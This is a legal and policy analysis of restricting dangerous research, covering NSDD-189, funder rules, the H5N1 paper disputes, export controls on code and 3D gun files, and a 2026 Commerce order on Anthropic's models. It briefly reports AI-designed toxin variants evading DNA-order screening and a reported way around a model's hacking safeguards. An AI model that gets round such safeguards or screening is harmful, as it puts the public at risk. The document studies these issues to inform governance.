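### Classify or leave open

The November plan was also hard to reconcile with the government's policy on the research it funds. President Reagan set that policy in 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control of such results, the government must classify them. Otherwise it may not restrict "the conduct or reporting" of the research, except as a statute provides.

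NSDD-189 protects universities from informal pressure and makes officials meet the legal test for classification. But it gives officials no compulsory option between secrecy and openness. Classification would have suited the flu papers badly because foreign health officials without American security clearances were among those who most needed the details. The government avoided a conflict with the directive by asking the authors to redact the papers voluntarily.

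Two board members, Michael Imperiale and David Relman, later argued that this gap needed filling. Imperiale had favoured publishing both flu papers and Relman had voted against publishing Fouchier's, but they agreed that some research is too sensitive to publish freely yet unsuitable for classification. Their paper informed the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), which notes that compulsory restrictions on such research would require a new directive or a specific statute. A new directive would be easier, since NSDD-189 is a president's instruction to the executive branch, which a later president can replace.

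A funder might try to avoid the problem by writing a right of review into the contract. The leading case on such clauses is *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991). Stanford competed for a $1.5 million NIH contract to study an artificial heart device. The contract would have required Stanford's researchers to get official approval before publishing preliminary results. Stanford refused the condition, and the NIH gave the work to another university.

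Judge Harold Greene, of the federal district court in Washington, held that the clause violated the First Amendment. The government relied on *Rust v. Sullivan*, a Supreme Court decision from earlier that year, which had allowed it to stop federally funded family planning clinics from advising patients about abortion. Greene replied that the clinics' staff could still speak freely outside the funded project, whereas Stanford's researchers could not have discussed their results anywhere. He also found the grounds for refusing approval too vague. They let officials block findings that might lead to mistaken conclusions or have adverse effects on the agency itself.

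In that case the NIH said it was worried that doctors might act on wrong results, whereas the concern with the flu papers was that somebody might act on correct ones. A clause limited to a defined hazard, with a deadline and an independent reviewer, would have a better chance in court than the one Greene struck down. His ruling does not bind other judges, and some agencies still use review clauses. A Department of Homeland Security official told the senators in 2012 that the department's life sciences research contracts typically allowed it to object to publication.

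If a funder requires a security review before publication, the work no longer counts as fundamental research under the export rules, so the university may need a licence before its foreign students can work on the project. Some universities refuse contracts that require such a review.

### What funders require

Most grant terms, by contrast, favor disclosure. Since July 2025 the NIH has required the researchers it funds to make their accepted papers freely available as soon as a journal publishes them. Its data policy, in force since January 2023, requires applicants to submit a plan for managing and sharing the data needed to validate and replicate their findings. They must share as much as is appropriate, but may justify limits on ethical, legal or technical grounds. The NIH's examples of such grounds include the terms of a patient's consent, risks to the people studied, and laws or policies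 that prohibit disclosure. They do not include a general exception for data that others could misuse. A researcher with such data would have to rely on another policy, such as the one on dangerous pathogens, or persuade the NIH that the hazard is an ethical reason for withholding the data.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other basic science at American universities, expects its grantees to share their primary data and supporting materials within a reasonable time. It allows exceptions to protect the people studied, the validity of results, the integrity of collections and the legitimate interests of investigators. Misuse is not on this list either. But under a separate NSF rule on national security, a researcher who thinks some results may need to be classified must promptly tell the NSF official in charge of the grant. This follows NSDD-189, under which results are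 either classified or left open.

Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, has a more flexible rule. Its grantees must make research data "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". They can keep data closed to protect their legitimate interests, including commercial ones, or because of other constraints, but must explain why in a data management plan. The separate duty to publicise results is subject to security rules. Applicants must say whether others could misuse their results, and the European Commission can then attach security conditions to the grant. If those conditions restrict disclosure, the researchers need written approval before releasing the information.

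The European approach addresses misuse at the start, when a project is still easy to change. However, it depends on applicants foreseeing the hazard and being willing to mention it while they are seeking funding. It also does little to protect the public from excessive secrecy, since a grantee with a commercial reason to close data doesn't need a safety reason.

A funder can usually waive a duty it created, so grant terms are easier to adapt to a hazard than FOIA, which has a closed list of exemptions. The drawback is that outsiders usually cannot challenge the waiver. If the NIH and a university agree to keep a dataset closed, another laboratory that wants it generally has no right to sue under the grant.

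### American policy on risky pathogens

The government issued its first general policy on such research on 29 March 2012, while the board was reconsidering the flu papers. Federal agencies had to review the projects they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, looking for seven kinds of result, such as making a virus spread more easily. If a project raised serious concern, the agency and the researchers would agree on a plan to reduce the risk. The plan could cover the content and timing of publications, and possibly who received them. If the plan was not enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop funding it.

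The policy dealt with the timing problem but did not create the sharing system that the board had asked for. In its first review, the NIH found 10 projects of concern, seven of them on influenza, among 381 that it funded outside its own laboratories. A second policy, in 2014, made universities and other research institutions responsible for finding such projects and managing their risks.

In May 2024 the White House published a single policy to replace both these rules and a separate framework for viruses that might cause a pandemic. It covers more pathogens and sets stricter requirements for the most dangerous experiments. Researchers must follow a plan approved by the funding agency when they communicate their results in any form. The policy applies as a condition of funding and gives agencies no power over journals.

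President Trump signed an executive order on biological research on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy took effect. Until a new policy was ready, the order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. It gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but that deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

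The order's provisions on publication mostly increase openness. The new policy must require institutions that receive federal money to report dangerous gain-of-function research, including work funded by others, and the government must publish information about the projects. This reporting must not compromise national security or legitimate intellectual property. The order does not set out a procedure for withholding methods from a scientific paper. Its main effect on publication is indirect, because experiments that are not funded do not lead to papers.

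Stopping an experiment protects the public better than redacting its results, because it also prevents laboratory accidents. But it only works when the danger is foreseeable. In 2001 Australian scientists working on pest control unexpectedly found a change to mousepox that defeated vaccination in mice, which raised fears that someone could do the same with smallpox. A funder that had checked their proposal for dangerous pathogens would probably have approved it.

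### When journals waived their own rules

Journals also impose disclosure duties, usually by requiring authors to share the data that others need to check a paper. After the flu dispute, Nature's editors decided that as a general policy they would neither remove key findings from a paper nor send them only to selected readers. Philip Campbell, then the editor-in-chief, explained the decision to the National Academies in 2016. He argued that redaction prevents other scientists from testing the work. As for selective sharing, he said nobody had settled who would hold the data, who would choose the recipients and by what criteria, or how a university could keep the information confidential.

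In 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, in a case of infant botulism. Researchers normally deposit a new gene sequence in a public database, but the Journal of Infectious Diseases let the California scientists publish without doing so because no known antitoxin appeared to work. The scientists and the journal's editors had consulted several federal agencies, and planned to release the sequence once a treatment was available.

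The exception was narrow and had a sensible end point. It let doctors learn that the toxin existed without giving an attacker the sequence. But the alarm turned out to be exaggerated. Another group published the bacterium's genome in late 2014, and further research found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types that an existing antitoxin could neutralise. Outside scientists might have discovered this sooner if they had had the sequence from the start. Withholding data because of a hazard generally makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the hazard is real.

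Science tried a more elaborate arrangement in October 2025. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, with colleagues at several other organisations, had tested the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. They used AI tools to design tens of thousands of variants of toxins and other harmful proteins on a computer, without making any of them, and the software missed many. Before publishing, the team worked with suppliers to improve the software, and the improved versions caught about 97 percent of the variants judged most likely to work.

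The full data and some of the code would have helped other researchers check these results, but would also have shown which designs still escaped detection. Science therefore allowed the authors to put this material under managed access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation based in Geneva, runs the scheme:

- **Vetting:** Applicants state who they are, where they work and why they want the material. Biosecurity experts then review the request.
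- **Tiers:** IBBIS sorts the material by hazard. The lowest tier contains summaries, and the higher ones contain detailed data and working software.
- **Conditions:** Approved users sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.
- **Changes over time:** IBBIS can open material that is no longer dangerous. If it closes, another trusted organisation is to take over, and Microsoft has given it money to maintain the scheme.

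This answers most of Campbell's questions. One organisation holds the data, the criteria are known, and the arrangements were in place when the paper came out. The flu researchers had none of these in 2012. The job was also easier, because fewer people urgently needed the protein data and no international agreement on virus samples was at stake.

The scheme still depends on trust. A confidentiality agreement lets IBBIS act against a user who leaks the data, but it does not undo the leak. Because the arrangement is private, a rejected applicant has no statutory right of appeal. Scientists who want to criticise the original study must get access from an organisation that its authors chose. The scheme would be easier to accept if it offered an independent appeal and IBBIS published the number of approvals and refusals.

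### Public money for open AI models

Governments have begun to fund AI models with the expectation that others will be able to use them. In August 2025 the NSF and the chipmaker Nvidia announced $152 million, $75 million of it from the NSF, for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, to build fully open models for scientific research. The European Commission ran a competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, whose four winners in 2024 shared €1 million and eight million hours of computing time on public supercomputers. The Commission expected the winners to release their models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use, or to publish their research findings, within a year.

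The European competition's terms let a winner keep its weights private for any reason, as long as it publishes its findings. A company could use this choice to withhold a dangerous model or, just as easily, to protect a profitable one. The terms therefore avoid a conflict between openness and safety by weakening the promise to the public.

The NSF's standard terms do not mention model weights, though a special condition in a particular award could go further. Suppose a university used an ordinary NSF grant to train a model that proved very good at finding software flaws. The NSF expects the university to share the weights if they count as supporting materials, but only encourages sharing if they count as software. The university could argue that the weights are software, since people run models. Other scientists could reply, as they might under the Shelby Amendment, that they need the weights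 to check the results.

If the university thought the model too dangerous to release, one of its two main options would be to tell the NSF that the weights might need to be classified. The president's classification order allows this, and provides for a grantee to protect information that seems to need classification while an agency decides. But the order forbids classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security, and if the weights were classified, users without clearances would lose access.

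The university could instead ask the NSF to accept limited sharing. NSDD-189 would not prevent this, because it limits the restrictions the government may impose, not those researchers choose themselves. The NSF might treat the hazard as a legitimate interest of the investigators, although that phrase more naturally describes a researcher's interest in publishing first than other people's interest in not being hacked. As with the flu papers, an agreement to limit access could also cause export rules to apply.

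Horizon Europe's terms handle the same case better. Weights produced with a grant are results of that grant, so the duty to publicise them is subject to security rules. Reviewers who saw the risk in the proposal could have required approval before release. If nobody saw the risk until the model was finished, the university could still withhold the weights under the "as closed as necessary" principle, at least if they count as research data, but it would have to record its reasons.

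At least one American funder already restricts the release of model weights, though to protect privacy rather than to prevent misuse. In 2025 the NIH told researchers who use its controlled-access human genetic data not to share generative AI models trained on the data, because the models might leak it. Everyone who uses the data must accept this condition before receiving it. A funder could set a similar condition for models with hazardous capabilities.

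Such a rule would need more specific terms than a general exception for security. A grant for an open model could require the developer to test for listed capabilities before release and report the results to a reviewer outside the project. If the reviewer found a serious added risk, the developer would offer the weights to vetted researchers first, and the reviewer would reconsider the decision after a fixed period. Applicants would know the terms before they accepted the money, and the limits would be much more specific than those in Stanford's contract. A court might still object to a government veto over publication, so the funder would be safer with an independent reviewer and a short deadline.

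The funder would also have to pay for somewhere to keep the restricted weights. A custodian such as IBBIS can send an approved scientist a table of protein designs, but many scientists could not run a very large model even if they received it. Giving them supervised access to the model on public computers would solve that problem and reduce the number of copies that could leak.

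## Export control of papers, code and design files

Export control covers information as well as goods. In the United States, the State Department licenses exports of the military items on its Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use items and some less sensitive military ones under the Export Administration Regulations. Both systems also apply to blueprints, instructions and software that would help someone make or use a listed item.

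### What counts as an export

Emailing a controlled blueprint to Germany or carrying it there on a laptop is an export. Showing it to a foreign national inside the United States is called a deemed export. If a company in Ohio explains a controlled process to an Indian engineer on its staff, the law treats that as an export to India. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign for this purpose. In the Commerce system, the deemed-export rule applies to source code, which people write and read, but not to object code, which a computer runs.

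Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the first step is to determine whether the item is "subject to" the regulations. If it is, whether the company needs a licence depends on the technology and the engineer's nationality. If it is not, the licensing rules do not apply, however dangerous the information is and wherever it goes. Separate rules still forbid Americans to help foreign nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programs without permission.

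### The exclusions for published work and research

The exclusion for published information takes most public information out of the Commerce Department's export controls. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Papers in open libraries, talks at conferences that any interested person can attend, and files on public websites all qualify. A manuscript can also qualify before it is accepted, when the author sends it to domestic or foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers, or to researchers doing fundamental research, and intends it to become public if accepted.

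The fundamental-research exclusion in section 734.8 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) covers technology and software that arise during fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. A laboratory can therefore discuss its results with foreign students before writing a paper. The exclusion does not cover controlled technology that somebody brings into the project. If a company lends a university the design of a controlled pump, a foreign student may need a licence to see the design but not to hear the research results.

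Together these rules can make it harder to share dangerous information cautiously than to publish it. Suppose an American virologist works out how to make a listed virus more dangerous. She can post the method on a public website without a licence, even though hostile governments can read it there. If she instead sends it to six foreign colleagues and asks them to keep it confidential, she may need a licence for some or all of them.

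In 2012, US government advisers wanted to give the details of the bird flu papers only to selected scientists. John Holdren, the president's science adviser, told a congressman that officials had found "serious legal and procedural hurdles" to setting up such a system in time, according to *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012) from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

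The exclusion for published information makes some sense, because a licence cannot keep information from people who can already read it, and requiring one before publication would raise constitutional doubts. But the exclusion does not require anyone to assess the hazard first. The author alone judges it, and no official reviews the decision. The people who run the scheme that now gives vetted scientists the withheld data on AI-designed toxins may have to consider export rules for each foreign applicant. Putting all the data online would have avoided this. BIS could reduce the problem by writing a general licence for vetted recipients, without changing the rules on publication.

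### The licence for Fouchier's manuscript

The European Union's 2009 export regulation had similar but narrower exemptions. It controlled listed pathogens, including highly pathogenic bird flu, and the technology for producing them. It exempted basic scientific research, the minimum information needed for a patent application, and information in the public domain, meaning information already available without restrictions. The regulation had no counterpart to the American allowance for manuscripts being sent to a journal, so when Ron Fouchier wanted to send his revised paper from Rotterdam to Science, in Washington, the Dutch government could treat this as an export.

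Dutch officials came to this position late. The American debate about the paper took them by surprise, according to Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on a biosecurity code of conduct for the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (*Gain-of-Function Debate*, 2015). Many officials wanted to block publication outright, but no law allowed it and export control was the only tool they had, according to an interview with him, *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*.

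Fouchier at first refused to apply for a permit. In April 2012 he told Nature that he would send the paper to Science without one, and that the Dutch government could not stop the journal from printing it because the First Amendment protected the journal. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he said. A ministry spokeswoman replied that he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. She said the ministry had analysed the regulation in detail and concluded that the exemption for basic research did not apply.

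Two days later the dispute reached the Dutch parliament. Henk van Gerven of the Socialist Party called the government's position scientific censorship and proposed a motion calling on it to lift its "publication ban and export ban". Henk Bleker, the junior minister responsible for foreign trade, answered that there was no publication ban. According to the record of the debate, Tweede Kamer's *VAO vogelgrieponderzoek Erasmus MC* (2012), he said the manuscript described technology that could be misused for military purposes, so exporting it required a licence. Van Gerven complained that the matter had dragged on for months. Bleker said the government could not rush a licence through in a morning, and that it was up to the scientist to apply for one.

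Bleker's distinction was legally correct but made little practical difference. Fouchier could have published in a Dutch journal without formally exporting anything. But he had written the paper for an American journal, and any journal with a website would have made it available worldwide within minutes.

On 23 April the government brought 30 experts to the foreign ministry in The Hague. They included Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, representatives of Science, Nature and the World Health Organization, and officials from countries including Indonesia and Vietnam. The meeting was meant to inform the Dutch decision, not to reach its own conclusions, according to Bleker's letter in Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012). Fouchier then applied for the licence under protest, and Bleker granted it on 27 April.

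A ministry announcement that day said Bleker had weighed freedom of research, health and safety, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). But in his letter to parliament, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), Bleker mentioned only the American advisory board's support for publication and the US government's decision to accept its advice. The Dutch government therefore had a power to stop the paper that the US government lacked, and used it largely to follow an American recommendation that was not binding in the US.

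### The Dutch court rulings

Erasmus Medical Center, Fouchier's employer, objected to the licence requirement because it did not want the licence to become a precedent. The government rejected the objection, and Erasmus sued. On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* summarises a ScienceInsider report on the ruling.

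Erasmus argued that the work was basic research because Fouchier wanted to understand how H5N1 could spread between mammals. The court replied that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal", so the work went beyond basic research. Erasmus also argued that the information was in the public domain, since Fouchier had used well-known methods. The court rejected this too. It held that judges should read the exceptions strictly to preserve the regulation, and that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic research.

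The ruling on public information seems right. Other scientists knew the methods but not which mutations Fouchier had found. The ruling on basic research is less convincing. The regulation's definition of basic research excluded work directed primarily at a specific practical aim, and Fouchier made the virus airborne to learn whether that was possible. Most experiments have a practical goal in that narrow sense, such as growing a crystal or breeding a mouse. But Fouchier had weakened his case by also promoting the work's value for vaccines and surveillance. Van der Bruggen thought this "not so coherent", though scientists who compete for grants have good reason to promise practical benefits.

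The court's reasoning about who should decide was stronger, since exporters who can exempt themselves are hardly subject to control. But requiring permits could be burdensome. Fouchier said that hundreds of papers a year on the listed pathogens would need them across the EU. He also pointed out that the list left out H7N9, a bird flu strain that had killed 43 people in China that year, so the ruling would not affect his plans to study it.

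Erasmus appealed, and in mid-2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled the ruling on procedural grounds. It held that the Haarlem court should not have heard the case, because Erasmus had received the licence it applied for. The appeal court did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government could require a licence for a manuscript.

The only ruling in the Dutch government's favour no longer stood, so the government went too far in believing that the litigation had vindicated its approach. According to van der Bruggen, most people involved nevertheless assumed that scientists still had to apply for a licence. A scientist who wanted a decision on the principle would have to refuse to apply and go to court first, or apply and be refused. Both options are unattractive when a rival may publish in the meantime, and publishing without a licence could lead to prison. The EU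 replaced its regulation in 2021 but kept the exemptions for basic research and the public domain, so the question remains open.

The case also left practical questions about conferences and emails. Fouchier had announced his first results at a meeting in Malta in September 2011, before anyone mentioned a licence. The Royal Academy suggested a permanent advisory committee that scientists could consult as their work progressed. According to van der Bruggen, the government declined in October 2014, saying its export control and biosecurity offices already had the expertise, though neither office is independent of the government.

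### Encryption code and the First Amendment

American courts have considered whether the government can require a licence before someone publishes computer code. In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption as a military asset because foreign governments and criminals could use it to hide their messages. The export rules' exclusion for published material did not cover encryption software. Anyone who wanted to put such a program online needed a licence first, since foreigners could download it.

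Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials told Junger that he could export a printed chapter containing encryption code without a licence, but that he might need one to send the same chapter electronically. Although anyone could type the printed code into a computer, officials defended the distinction by arguing that they were controlling the working program and not the ideas in it. President Clinton's 1996 order on encryption exports had given the same reason.

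In 1999, Bernstein won in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Two of the three judges held that source code was expression when cryptographers used it to state ideas precisely and check each other's work, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The dissenting judge, Nelson, called encryption source code "a building tool". A year later the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, ruled for Junger on broader grounds. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

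These rulings are weaker precedents than their reputation suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the Bernstein opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the case became moot before they could. The opinion binds nobody, and it left open whether object code was speech. The Junger ruling still stands, but it only set the test for the lower court to apply. Under that test, intermediate scrutiny, a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restrict no more speech than it needs to. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether the regulations met that test, and the government had by then relaxed them.

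The Second Circuit showed in 2001 how a government could win under the same test. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* concerned a website that had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that programmers can communicate in code, including object code, but it upheld a federal ban on distributing the program. The ban applied because the program could make a computer decrypt a disc, and the court held that this capacity was not speech.

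The encryption exception survives in a much weaker form. The Code of Federal Regulations still controls published encryption software unless its source code meets certain conditions. For years the main condition was that publishers email the government to say where the code was. Since 2021, most publishers who use standard encryption methods have not had to send that email. The government had strong reasons besides the court cases to loosen the rules, because online banking and shopping depend on encryption and American companies wanted to sell it abroad.

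### Defense Distributed and the gun files

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. The pistol has no serial number, so the police cannot trace it. Within days the State Department told the company to take the files down while it decided whether they were technical data on the Munitions List. By then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times.

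The company sued in 2015. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, refused to let it post the files while the case continued. The majority reasoned that a wrongful ban would harm the company only until the case ended, whereas nobody could undo a wrongful release. Judge Warren had reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb article, although a hydrogen bomb is far more dangerous than a plastic pistol. The majority did not decide whether the company was likely to win on free speech.

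In June 2018 the government settled, agreeing to let the company publish the files, to take them off the Munitions List and to pay about $40,000 of the company's legal costs. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued on 30 July, and the next day a federal judge in Seattle, Robert Lasnik, stopped the release. In 2019 he set aside the State Department's decision because the department had not given Congress the required notice or properly explained why it no longer considered the files a danger.

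The State Department tried again in January 2020 as part of a plan to move most civilian guns from its own list to the Commerce Department's. Commerce's rules exclude published information from control. That exclusion would have freed any gun file posted online, so Commerce wrote an exception to it. In its rule that month, Commerce stressed that moving the guns did not deregulate them and that exporters would still need authorization, including to release related technology to foreigners inside the country.

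The exception, section 734.7(c), covers software or technology for producing a gun, or the frame or receiver that forms its core, when three conditions hold:

- Someone makes it available by posting it on the internet.
- It is in an electronic format, such as G-code, a set of instructions for a machine's movements.
- It is ready to go into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool that will use it to make the frame, the receiver or the whole gun.

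As written, the exception does not cover a printed diagram, a lecture on gunsmithing or a file for a magazine. It also seems not to cover a drawing that needs a good deal of work before a machine can use it. Commerce thus left most writing about guns alone and controlled the form that takes the least skill to use.

The states also sued over the 2020 rules, and another federal judge in Seattle, Richard Jones, kept the files under the State Department's control. The Ninth Circuit vacated his order in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. The transfer took full effect on 26 May 2021 (Federal Register, 2021). Commerce updated the exception in 2024 to match new item numbers, and its September 2025 rule on gun exports left the exception in place.

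The exception does not stop Americans from sharing gun files with other Americans. Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its website, refuses people outside the United States and sends the files by encrypted transfer. This is a loose form of managed access, introduced after the original Liberator files had already spread.

### New Jersey's ban and the Third Circuit

In 2018 New Jersey went further than the federal government and made it a crime to give anyone in the state except licensed gun manufacturers digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, magazine or other component. The law is not an export control, but the lawsuit over it has produced the most important recent ruling on code as speech.

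On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey and nearby states, unanimously rejected a challenge by Defense Distributed, which had argued that all computer code is protected expression. Writing for the court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. She rejected the comparison with a musical score because playing music is always expressive and writing a score does not enable it to carry out a task. She added that a bank robbery may be an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but this does not make it speech. Otherwise a ban on distributing ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, would be constitutionally suspect.

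Krause told courts to look at the facts of each case, including whether the code is source or object code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates. She did not apply this test to the gun files because the company had not explained in its complaint what they contained or how they worked, and had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add those details.

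Both sides have overstated the result. The Third Circuit found that the company had not shown a constitutional barrier, but Everytown Law, the legal arm of a gun-control group, titled its article *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). A better-prepared plaintiff could still argue that particular files express something, such as a design idea that other gunsmiths study and modify. The court also made a substantive ruling that people who want First Amendment protection for code must first show that it is expressive. Yet the company's co-plaintiff, in Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), blamed the loss largely on "legal technicalities" and gaps in the record.

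The Third Circuit refused a rehearing in April. In August Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". They argue that the appeals courts now disagree, and Krause's criticism of the musical score comparison gives them some support. New Jersey initially chose not to respond, but it filed its opposition on 25 November after the Court asked for one. By 2 December the justices had not decided whether to take the case, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026).

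### What a file expresses and what it does

The published exclusion is a Commerce Department rule, and the department can change it. The 2018 export statute exempts such rules from the usual public comment requirement and from most ordinary judicial review. The exceptions for encryption and guns show that regulators will narrow the exclusion when they think a published file is too useful to the wrong people. They could do the same for another kind of file, and a challenger would probably have to rely on the Constitution.

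The free-speech objection is that such an exception makes people ask an official for permission before they publish. Judges distrust such prior restraints partly because a censor can delay or refuse without having to prove harm. Export law also reaches speech meant for other Americans, because foreigners can use public websites too. And exceptions can spread, since a government that may require a license for one kind of file because it is dangerous may be tempted to require one for the manual that explains it.

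The government can reply that it regulates such files for what they do. A gun file directs a printer, and its user need not understand it, agree with it or even open it. On this view, the exception is closer to a rule about machine parts than to censorship, and the people it restricts can still describe the same design in words. *Corley* and Krause's opinion both support this argument.

The reply fits a file that goes straight into a printer, which may be why Commerce wrote its exception around that feature. It fits source code less well, because programmers read source code as well as run it. It would hardly fit Fouchier's manuscript, which could help only a reader who understood it and had the skill and the laboratory to repeat the work. An American official who demanded a licence for the manuscript would therefore be regulating what it told people. The Dutch government could demand one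 because the European rules depended on the subject of the information, regardless of whether a person or a machine would use it.

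## Export control of AI models and their weights

On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added AI model weights to its export control list for the first time. The Trump administration dropped the rule before any company had to comply with it. In June 2026, the department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two of its models.

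### The January 2025 rule

The new category, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models that took at least 10^26 computational operations to train, including fine-tuning. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that advanced models could help non-experts develop chemical or biological weapons and support cyberattacks. It used computing power as a proxy for what a model could do, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. The bureau did not think any existing model met the criteria but expected some to do so soon, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025).

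Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would have presumed against granting one for most destinations outside a list of close allies. Companies based in the United States or a listed country could have avoided the requirement if they met certain conditions. The rule also covered weights trained abroad in data centres that used controlled American chips.

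BIS left out a good deal:

- **Published weights:** The category did not cover any model whose weights were already published.
- **Weaker closed models:** It did not cover a closed model that took fewer operations to train than the largest published one.
- **Models built on published weights:** A company could train a published model further and keep the result closed. The new weights stayed outside the category if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher.

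Under the second exclusion, the threshold could rise with the training compute of the largest published model. If that model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 would have needed no licence, even though it exceeded the original threshold. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that developers could make this comparison themselves or ask BIS to do it. A Chinese company might therefore have loosened the controls on American companies by publishing a large enough model.

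This is sensible in principle, since a licence achieves little when a foreign government can download an equally capable model. But the number of operations is a crude measure of capability. A well-designed closed model could be much better at finding software flaws than a larger published one and still fall outside the controls.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS did not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removed category 4E091.

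Unpublished weights can be subject to the export regulations even if they have no control category of their own. The government can then require a licence in particular cases by writing to the exporter.

### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from wide release because the model was capable of hacking. On 9 June 2026 the company released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards against use for hacking. According to a Reuters story on teiss, a person close to the company said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

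Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence for any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country), including deemed export" of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). The order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

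Lutnick did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials seemed to have learned of a way around the model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic had a product to defend, and outsiders cannot check its account because the government has not published its evidence.

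Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The second is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

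The second ground is a poor fit for a worldwide ban. It could justify keeping Fable 5 from a Chinese front company, but it is hard to see how it justifies keeping the model from a Canadian programmer or an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco. Letters of this kind are common in the chip trade, where they usually concern particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented.

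Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other departments had reviewed the decision and that no interagency review was required (S&P Global, 2026). Whether review was required is debatable for the first ground, because the 2018 act sets up an interagency process for identifying emerging technologies.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. He wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" with the government and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Listed partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards against public misuse. This was a form of managed access, but the government chose the users and did not publish its criteria.

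On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that he confirmed this in another letter to the company.

### Whether using a model is an export

A customer who uses Fable 5 sends requests and receives answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Lutnick nevertheless treated this access as a "release" of controlled technology.

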